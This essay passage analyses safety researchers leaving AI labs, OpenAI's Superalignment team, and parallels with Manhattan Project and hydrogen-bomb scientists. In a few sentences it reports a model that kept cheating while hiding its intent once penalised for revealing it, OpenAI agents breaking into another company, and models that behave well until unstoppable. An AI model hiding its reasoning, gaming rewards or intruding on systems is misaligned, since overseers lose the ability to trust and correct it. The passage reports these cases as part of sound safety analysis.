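| 50% | 5.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 (50/50) |
| 70% | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.6 (84/16) |
| 90% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 9.1 (99/1) |

Spreading safety researchers across labs is much better than concentrating them when the labs are about equally advanced, but nearly all of them should work at the leading lab when it is far ahead. If every lab near the frontier could cause a catastrophe, whether or not it came first, dividing the researchers evenly would be best no matter how large the lead was.

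With a square root, returns diminish from the first person onwards, but some work needs a minimum number of people. Three may be too few to run a serious test of a model, or to win an argument with the executives who want to release it. If a group achieved nothing until it had 60 members, dividing 100 people equally would leave every group too small. Shlegeris's example of ten insiders suggests that the minimum is low, at least for engineers who can install safeguards themselves.

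Whether safety staff should gather at one lab or spread out also depends on the kind of work they do. Published research helps any lab that reads it, so researchers lose little by gathering where the computing power and colleagues are best. But a filter or monitoring system protects only the models of the lab that runs it, so the engineers who build these have more reason to spread out, as long as the less careful labs will let them work.

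In 2024 several of OpenAI's safety researchers, including Jan Leike and John Schulman, left for Anthropic, although Schulman later moved to Thinking Machines. By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly equal models and Google was close behind. With the leaders so close, the calculation favours spreading safety-minded researchers across the labs, and one more careful engineer would probably add more at OpenAI or Google than at Anthropic. But she might achieve less there than the square root in the calculation implies if managers turn down her requests.

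### Evaporative cooling

Physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. Each takes more than an average share of the energy, so the atoms left behind are colder on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied this idea to people in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). He suggested that when a cult becomes more fervent after a failed prophecy, the reason might be that the doubters left first and took their moderating influence with them. The more usual explanation is that believers who have given up a great deal can't bear to admit a mistake.

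Suppose ten people at a lab each have a different level of concern about catastrophe, from 1 to 10, for an average of 5.5. If the three most worried leave, the average falls to 4, although nobody has changed their mind.

Objections can fall by more than average concern does. Suppose people object to a risky release only if their concern is at least 6. Five of the original ten would object, but only two of the remaining seven. If everyone's concern then moved halfway towards their group's average, four people in the full group would still object. In the smaller group, the most worried person would drop from 7 to 5.5, so nobody would object.

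Yudkowsky adds that once the outliers have gone, someone else becomes the oddball. A person who disagrees with everything makes people with milder doubts stand out less, so a lab that loses its most tiresome critic may also hear less from several others.

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* relies on anecdotes, such as a mailing list that moved to the left after insults drove its libertarians away, and on *When Prophecy Fails*, a classic but later disputed study of a flying-saucer cult. The arithmetic is sound regardless, but it assumes that the worried leave first, that nobody like them arrives, and that their resignations don't make the remaining staff more worried. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke publicly about the danger because Jacob Coxon had left.

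Coxon's resignation prompted a newer version of the argument. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, divides lab staff into people who would rather be doing something else but think AI will kill everyone without them, and people who love the work. In his account, the first group slows the lab from inside. He expects all of them to leave eventually, after which the second group will be "free to do its bidding" and will rush ahead. He then jokes that the enthusiasts will go home too, since superintelligence will arrive without them, so progress will stop and start forever. His serious claim, that the lab will speed up after the first group leaves, holds only if the worried staff were slowing it down. If managers ignored them, or if they worked on capabilities as Coxon did, their departure would not remove anything that was slowing the lab.

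### OpenAI after the first exits

OpenAI has lost more safety-minded staff than any other lab, so it is the natural test case for these ideas. In the first wave, Dario Amodei's group left around the end of 2020 and Paul Christiano followed in 2021. Under the simplest version of evaporative cooling, the company should have cared less about catastrophic risk from then on.

OpenAI seemed, at least in public, to care more about safety. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in early 2021 to work on alignment, and Daniel Kokotajlo joined in 2022. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to study how to control superintelligence. The company warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

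Competition for safety researchers may have been one reason. Leike told The New Yorker in 2026 that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). By 2023 a dissatisfied safety researcher could go to Anthropic, so OpenAI had to give its own researchers a reason to stay. If so, the founding of Anthropic helped bring about OpenAI's largest safety commitment, at least on paper.

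*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never got the promised computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Research teams at OpenAI received a quarterly allocation and could ask for more chips between allocations. Executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests, even though its total was nowhere near 20%. The New Yorker's sources put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, mostly on the oldest machines. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the promise had never been realistic.

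The comparison between 20% and 1% or 2% is a little unfair to OpenAI, because nobody had defined the promise, though that vagueness also made it a poor reason to stay. One of Kahn's sources said the promise might have meant 20% in each of four years, or 5% a year, or very little until the last year. At 5% a year, if the company's total had doubled since July 2023, the team would have been due about 2.5% of the new total. On that reading OpenAI still fell short, but not tenfold.

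### How many safety staff left in 2024

OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Kokotajlo estimated that by August only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable human work. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Those who left included co-founder Schulman, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu.

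Fourteen out of 30 is just under half, though some later accounts say "more than half". The estimate comes from one former employee, who left in April and was strongly critical of the company. It depends on whom he counted, but the names of those who left and the closure of the team make it plausible.

Hiring changed the workforce at least as much. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI grew from about 770 people in November 2023 to 1,700 less than a year later. If Kokotajlo's 30 had been there throughout, hiring alone would have cut their share of the staff from 3.9% to 1.8%. Departures cut it further, to 0.9%. An organiser who wants to keep a lab's culture careful should therefore watch recruitment as closely as resignations. The other frontier labs have also hired heavily for non-research jobs. SignalFire (2026) found that their sales, marketing and design departments now closely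 resemble those of big technology companies.

OpenAI later also closed Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left in October 2024, and its staff joined other teams, according to Fortune (2024). In early 2026 the company closed its mission alignment team and reassigned its seven members. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* makes clear that the team's job was to promote the company's mission, not to align models, so closing it was a smaller loss for safety than its name suggests.

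Staff who might resign can restrain a company, but they lose this influence when they leave. OpenAI's leaders dropped their 2017 idea of selling the technology to rival powers after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy at the time, told The New Yorker that the prospect of losing staff always seemed to matter more to Sam Altman than the danger of a war between great powers. If Hedley is right, OpenAI lost some of its restraint whenever people with such objections left. By November 2023, staff were using the threat of resignation to bring Altman back.

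### What safety work continued

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that the new arrangement might be better than a separate safety group, but accepted that critics had reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who sit beside the people training a model can see problems sooner, but they also have managers whose first concern is the model.

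OpenAI kept publishing safety research. In December 2024 it described deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In March 2025 its researchers reported that when they penalised a model for revealing plans to cheat in its written reasoning, it often kept cheating and hid its intention. The finding was awkward for a company that sells reasoning models, but useful to other labs. Later that year OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, published work on training models not to act covertly against their users' wishes.

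OpenAI also kept hiring safety researchers. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak was at the British government's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo, and both later joined OpenAI. The company could therefore still attract people with strong reputations in safety after the many departures of 2024. But new hires make up for departures only if they stay and managers listen to them. OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni in the autumn of 2026, in the dispute over sensitive information, and David Robinson resigned at about the same time.

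Whether safety findings change a lab's decisions is a better measure than how many safety teams it has, and by that measure OpenAI's record is mixed. In 2024, staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, according to sources who spoke to Fortune. In the autumn of 2026, with fewer of its original safety researchers left, OpenAI still shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Its agents had broken into another company that summer, so OpenAI may have acted because it feared a repeat, not because its researchers had persuaded it.

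Altman's own remarks leave room for doubt. Tech Brew reported that he told The New Yorker he felt his outlook did not match much of traditional AI safety, and that the company would keep running safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". He may mean only that he prefers testing current products to theorising about future ones, as he and Greg Brockman wrote after Leike resigned. Testing can catch a model that misbehaves in tests, but it gives less protection against one that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

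### Why the departures may not be the cause

The pattern of resignations and closed teams at OpenAI would look the same whether its culture weakened because careful people left or they left because it was weakening.

The order of events favours the second explanation for at least part of the decline. Executives were already refusing Superalignment's requests while Leike was still at OpenAI. In 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve the charter's promise to help a careful rival that was about to succeed first. According to The New Yorker, Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger, and felt that OpenAI had betrayed most of its charter. He left more than a year later. Kokotajlo's doubts also began before the board crisis of November 2023, and he regretted not leaving sooner.

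Sutskever's case comes closest to showing an effect of departure itself. He stopped working at OpenAI in November 2023 because he had voted to dismiss Altman and lost, not because his team was short of chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties grew worse afterwards because he was the only member with enough standing to win it computing power. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had been there from the start. Even if the five are right, the same crisis strengthened Altman and removed board members who worried about AGI, so Sutskever's absence can't be the only cause.

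The causes in these two explanations can also reinforce each other. Managers refuse a request, a researcher leaves, and managers then refuse the next request, which has one fewer supporter. The decline starts with the first refusal, and each departure makes it worse.

If a lab's culture is declining for reasons other than departures, a researcher who leaves does less harm than the lab's later state suggests, because much of the decline would have happened even if she had stayed. A junior member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who left in early 2024 probably did little harm, since even the team's leaders couldn't get computing power. Sutskever's departure would probably have done more harm before the board crisis than anyone's did after it.

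### What happens to firms whose staff start rivals

Management researchers have studied employees who leave to found competitors, though not at AI labs. In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002), Damon Phillips followed Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996. Lawyers who left to start a new firm took with them skills, contacts and ways of working. This transfer made the new firm more likely to survive and the parent more likely to fail.

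*Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?* (Campbell, Ganco, Franco and Agarwal, 2012) uses American census records that link workers in legal services to their employers. High earners were less likely to leave than low earners, but those who did leave were more likely to go to a new venture. Losing people to new ventures hurt the old firm more than losing them to established competitors. A founder can take a working team along, while someone who joins an established company usually has to fit into its existing team.

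*A Good Riddance?* (McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee, 2009), a paper on makers of disk-array data storage systems, argues that a spin-off can benefit the parent company's technology as well as damage it. A departure might, for example, end a dispute over direction or force managers to reconsider how they work.

Both effects are plausible at OpenAI. Amodei's group included much of the team behind GPT-3, so its departure must have slowed the company. The departure also ended a long quarrel between Amodei and Brockman, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two years later. Google DeepMind's losses may be closer in scale to those of the law firms. Nolan reported that by August 2026, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, the lab's protein-prediction system, had left. By then Jeff Dean had also left to start a company with three well-known colleagues.

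None of the three studies measured whether the parent became less careful. A spin-off that damages the parent's business may be partly good news for a worried researcher because it may slow a lab she thinks is reckless, although a struggling lab may also cut its precautions to catch up. If the spin-off instead helps the parent, and the people who left were the ones asking for more testing, the parent may build better models sooner and with fewer objections.

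## A finished case: the scientists of the atomic and hydrogen bombs

The departures from today's AI labs are too recent to judge, but the outcome of an earlier case is known. Many scientists in the American nuclear weapons programme of the 1940s and 1950s feared both that their work could destroy civilisation and that an enemy would build the weapons first if they stopped. One left quietly, several objected from inside, and Edward Teller helped to found a rival laboratory. Wartime secrecy ruled out resigning in public, and the closest equivalent was a campaign the scientists ran after the war.

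### Rotblat's silent departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came with a British team in early 1944 to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He had justified joining by the need to stop Hitler from getting such a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on leaving the project, he recalls a dinner that March with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, as the bomb programme was known. Groves said the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany.

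He still stayed for another nine months. In late 1944 an American intelligence team reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. According to a 2005 note in The New York Review of Books, Rotblat later said that this news, not Groves's remark, made him leave. The note's author knew of no other scientist who quit for that reason. Rotblat's justification had depended on a fact that somebody could check, so he knew when it no longer held.

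When Rotblat asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, because it gave dates for conversations that had never happened. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

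Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which Los Alamos tested the following July. His silence may have mattered more than the loss of his work. He thought that fear of a German bomb had been the main motive for many of his colleagues too, and a few of them might have followed him if they had known why he left. In Granovetter's model, a person with a threshold of 1 won't act until she knows that one other person has.

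Perhaps few scientists would have followed Rotblat out of the project. He believed that most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it would be used. Those who did have scruples most often told him that they stayed out of curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, or feared for their careers. Waiting for the test was a damaging form of the effectiveness trap, because it left only three weeks for that debate before the bombing of Hiroshima.

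### What Rotblat did next

Back in Britain, Rotblat moved into medical physics, where he could be surer that his research would do good. He helped organise the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, and in 1955 he signed a manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell on the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, the manifesto led to the first of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss disarmament. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

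Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) summarises the case for Pugwash's influence. People closely involved in negotiating the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty on missile defences credited the conferences directly. Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Pugwash did this on very little money. In 1963 its American branch thought it needed $50,000 a year, but it usually had to manage on about half of that.

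The size of the effect is uncertain. Francis Sejersted, who chaired the Nobel committee, said in his *Award ceremony speech* only that Pugwash "probably played a not insignificant part" in the agreements of 1963, 1968 and 1972. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had not reviewed a detailed case. The review he was summarising, Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review report* (2019), lists the privacy of the meetings as one obstacle to research, and Kraft (2018) notes that historians know remarkably little about such groups' impact. Governments also had their own reasons to sign, particularly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

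It is also unclear how much Rotblat's resignation contributed to Pugwash. At the conferences he met former Manhattan Project colleagues who had stayed until the bomb was finished, so scientists did not have to leave early to campaign later. Leaving may have made him more trustworthy to Soviet scientists, but it also led the United States to bar him for nearly 20 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anti-Bomb Activist Wins Peace Nobel*. Almost all the good one can credit to him came from what he did over the following decades rather than from the work he withheld in 1945.

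### Two objections to bombing Japan

Most of the scientists who objected from inside worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor. By 1945 the laboratory had largely finished its part of the project, so its staff had more time than the staff at Los Alamos to think about what would follow.

In June a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote to advise the government against a surprise attack on Japan. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They based this on what would happen after the war:

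1. Other countries already knew the basic science, so secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years.
2. A lead in numbers would not make it safe, because a weaker enemy would be tempted to strike first.
3. Only international control, backed by real inspection, could prevent an arms race. A country that had used such a weapon without warning would find it hard to win the trust that control required.
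4. If control was unlikely anyway, the United States should keep the bomb hidden for as long as possible to delay the race and extend its lead.

On this reasoning, an early attack was a mistake whether or not a treaty was possible. But the fourth point also counted against the demonstration they recommended, so officials who doubted that the Soviets would agree to a treaty had little reason to stage it.

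In June 1945, Franck and his colleagues expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They were less accurate in thinking that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be available in ten years, since the army dropped one of about that size on Nagasaki two months later. Even these well-informed critics misjudged how soon the bomb would be ready, because Groves allowed scientists to know only what their own jobs required.

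The report went to the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy. The committee's scientific panel, made up of four physicists including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its members also said they had no special competence in political and military problems. The panel was judging how to end the war with Japan, while Franck's group was mostly concerned with the arms race afterwards. Objectors who want to change a decision have to address the problem the decision-makers are trying to solve, and Franck's group had said little to show that a demonstration would make Japan surrender.

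The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had already tried to reach the president through James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, who refused to pass on his memorandum. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 colleagues then asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard had first wanted to oppose any use of the bomb, but moderated the text over several drafts to win more signatures.

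*Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes how Szilard's petition fared at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Many people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were willing to sign it, but the military stopped it on the grounds that it implied a usable weapon existed. Teller was supposed to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed to have given in.

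Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels, which ran through him. His deputy passed it to him, but he did not send it to the Secretary of War's office until August. An assistant there marked it secret and filed it, and Truman never saw it. Routing the petition through Groves let the person who objected to it most strongly control when it arrived, which a reporting channel outside management is supposed to prevent.

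Truman might not have changed his mind if he had read the petition. In late July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have argued that this met the petition's condition, although the declaration didn't mention the atomic bomb or say whether Japan could keep its emperor.

While the petition was circulating, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser looking for evidence against Szilard, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents. Szilard was too eminent to suffer much, but most of the signers were junior. Somebody later compiled two lists that classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. According to the National Museum of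 Nuclear Science & History, few signers worked on weapons after the war, because many could not get a security clearance and others objected to the work. The post-war laboratories therefore had fewer people who had been willing to object in writing.

### The campaign for civilian control

The same scientists were much more successful when they campaigned publicly. After Hiroshima the bomb's existence was no longer secret, and Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. The War Department supported the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role. Many scientists preferred a bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put a civilian commission in charge. They formed associations, spoke to the press and lobbied in Washington. Truman signed a version of McMahon's bill in August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army at the start of 1947.

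The scientists still had to be careful about what they revealed. After Japan's surrender, the Manhattan District, the army office in charge of the project, wrote to Szilard that its limits on releasing information remained in force. But a scientist didn't have to reveal how a bomb worked to explain why generals shouldn't run the programme.

In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it for use in the campaign. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes an officer who explained that the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. The army agreed but removed several passages with no technical content. In one sentence, which Wellerstein later read under the ink, the scientists feared that unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany".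 The report had failed inside the project in June 1945, but it became useful outside the project less than a year later. That is some reason for an AI researcher to write her objection down even when she expects to lose.

The campaign had several advantages over the petition. The scientists were supporting one of two bills, and every member of Congress would have to choose between them. The scientists were also suddenly famous, and Groves could not hold back a newspaper article as he had the petition. They also asked for less, since the McMahon bill settled who would control the weapons but did not commit the government to building fewer of them. International control, which Franck's committee had considered essential, never came about.

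### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The law that set up the civilian commission also gave it a General Advisory Committee of scientists, and Oppenheimer was the committee's first chairman. Objectors who had needed Groves's permission to write to the president in 1945 now had an official way to advise the government.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether the United States should begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". This weapon uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger reaction. The eight members present all opposed the effort. They estimated that the Super would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

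Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the hydrogen bomb, which they considered a potential weapon of genocide. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response to a proposed joint pledge. They thought other countries could probably detect a test, so the pledge might work even without inspectors.

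This was careful advice from people with great authority, and it offered the military an alternative: more production of atomic explosives and smaller bombs for the battlefield. The commission decided that it could not settle the question alone and sent it to Truman with the committee's advice attached, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead.

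The petition had failed because Truman never received it. He did receive the committee's 1949 objection to the hydrogen bomb, but he rejected it. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and become a real rival, and the committee had told the government that the hydrogen bomb would probably work. Other respected scientists were also pressing for it. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, opposed the bomb and wrote in his diary that the physicist Ernest Lawrence and his allies were "drooling at the prospect".

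Los Alamos exploded the first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon three years later. In the 1970s, with access to the declassified advice, the physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. His opinion carries some weight because he had run a laboratory that designed these weapons, but nobody can know whether Stalin would have honoured a pledge.

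In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which Oppenheimer had advised, took away his security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the accusations. Teller testified against him.

### Teller gets a second laboratory

Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since the war. In October 1945 he told Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it, and scientists could at most delay it by some years. Founders of AI labs have also argued that nobody can prevent a technology that is possible, and in 2026 Amodei was asking for roughly the kind of delay Teller described. Teller thought Los Alamos was neglecting the hydrogen bomb in favour of ordinary atomic bombs. He publicly called the situation there catastrophic, left for the University of Chicago and lobbied with the Air Force for a second laboratory.

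He may have misjudged the cause of the delay. Los Alamos never stopped work on the hydrogen bomb. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of a thesis on the project, describes several bottlenecks, including shortages of computing power and of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. A more enthusiastic director could not have removed these by himself. In March 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with the idea that made the weapon practical.

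Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, argues that the usual story gives Teller too much credit for the second laboratory. Lawrence already had a site at Livermore, near Berkeley, where he was building a giant particle accelerator. The accelerator failed but left a usable facility. A group of young Berkeley physicists under York and Hugh Bradner had also done well measuring a nuclear test in 1951. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, had opposed a second laboratory but later testified that the existing site and staff changed their minds. York recalled that the proposal now required much less money at the start and that a small team could begin at once.

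Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 people and York acting as director without the title. York had planned for it mainly to support Los Alamos, but it soon tried its own designs, often reworking ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. Its tests in Nevada in 1953 and at Bikini in 1954 fell so far short of their expected power that observers called them "fizzles". By then it had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, double that of the year before. A new laboratory with that record might have lost its funding, but Livermore's patron wanted a second laboratory whether or not the first designs worked.

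### What competition did to weapons work

Los Alamos, not Livermore, produced the first hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos tested it two months after Livermore opened, using a design idea that was by then more than a year and a half old. The threat of a second laboratory may have made Los Alamos hurry, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of Truman's order and the Korean War.

The effect of competition is clearer later in the decade. At a Navy conference in 1956, Teller promised a hydrogen bomb small enough for a missile launched from a submarine. Such weapons were then the size of a truck. According to a Livermore official quoted in Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry*, Teller was offering one between a tenth and a twentieth of the size everybody else thought possible. Livermore later designed the warhead. Like a new AI lab that trails its competitors, Livermore put little pressure on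 Los Alamos until it could build something the customer wanted.

In her doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis asks why Los Alamos and Livermore developed such different strategies despite having nearly identical missions. She points to military demand, support in Congress for competition, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, and Livermore's position as the "second lab". These incentives help explain why Livermore tried ideas that Los Alamos had passed over, since a newcomer that only repeated what Los Alamos did well would have had trouble justifying its existence. In *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), a newspaper article that draws on her research, Francis describes Livermore as a second laboratory intended to compete with Los Alamos and create new ideas.

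The staff seem to have taken the contest seriously, although both laboratories worked for the same government. A Livermore scientist joked in the 1980s that "the Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy", according to a magazine article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the terms of the race models, people can mind losing to a colleague at another laboratory almost as much as losing to an adversary. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI can likewise speed both up even if neither thinks the other is evil.

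Los Alamos remained a leading weapons laboratory after Livermore was founded. It lost Teller and its monopoly, but Livermore drew its early staff largely from Berkeley. The case therefore shows little about what happens when a lab's most careful people leave for a splinter lab.

Competition also led the two laboratories to criticize each other's work. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told Washington Monthly that anyone who wanted to hear what was wrong with a big laser project at Livermore should ask people at Los Alamos. But rivals can misjudge each other's work, as Livermore scientists did when they reviewed a Los Alamos warhead at the end of the Cold War and wrongly concluded that the design was unsafe.

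Teller wanted faster work, not more caution, so Livermore's history can't show whether a careful founder stays careful. It does suggest that a rival can speed up a field even when one government pays for both laboratories and tells them not to duplicate each other's work. It is harder to say whether the extra speed made the world more dangerous. Missiles on submarines are difficult to destroy in a surprise attack, and many strategists think these missiles reduced the temptation to strike first, which had worried Franck's committee.

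### Where the comparison breaks down

The American government was the bomb scientists' only customer, and Truman could start or stop its whole programme. Objectors therefore knew whom to persuade, and if they failed, the matter was settled. An AI researcher can appeal to more people, including directors, investors, customers and legislators, but even if she persuades her own chief executive, other labs can continue their work.

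There was also no market for hydrogen bombs. The designers at Los Alamos held no shares that would gain value from a successful test, and Rotblat listed curiosity and careers among his colleagues' reasons for staying, but not wealth. AI researchers have the same reasons to stay, and many also have a fortune at stake. Bombs had no everyday users either, so nobody would have lost a useful product if the government had stopped. A pause in AI development would delay real benefits, so opponents of a pause have an argument that the bomb's defenders lacked.

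Secrecy made leaving and objecting much less effective in 1944 than they are now. Officials could threaten Rotblat with arrest for explaining himself to a colleague. OpenAI's old exit agreement put people's shares at risk, which is serious but didn't stop Kokotajlo from speaking, and Coxon reached more than 100 million people overnight. So AI researchers can probably achieve more by objecting than the failures of 1945 suggest. The campaign of 1946 is a closer parallel, because the scientists could speak publicly about policy while keeping technical secrets.

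The scientists also broadly agreed about what their weapon would do. Franck's committee and the panel that rejected its advice both knew that one bomb could wreck a city, and they argued about how governments would respond. AI researchers disagree about whether the disaster will happen at all. The hydrogen bomb was a little more like AI, because the General Advisory Committee warned that only building and testing one could show whether it would work, though its members could already estimate the area it would destroy.

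The committee could also accept the risk that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb first, because the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. A lab that believes the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive advantage has no comparable deterrent, so it will find the committee's argument for restraint less convincing.

A nuclear weapon destroys a city only if somebody uses it. Rotblat and the petitioners lost in 1945, but governments have not used the bomb in war since Nagasaki, which left decades in which treaties could still reduce the danger. Many safety-minded AI researchers fear a system that could cause a catastrophe without anybody deciding to use it. If they are right, someone who loses the argument over building it may not have another fifty years to work on reducing the danger, as Rotblat did.
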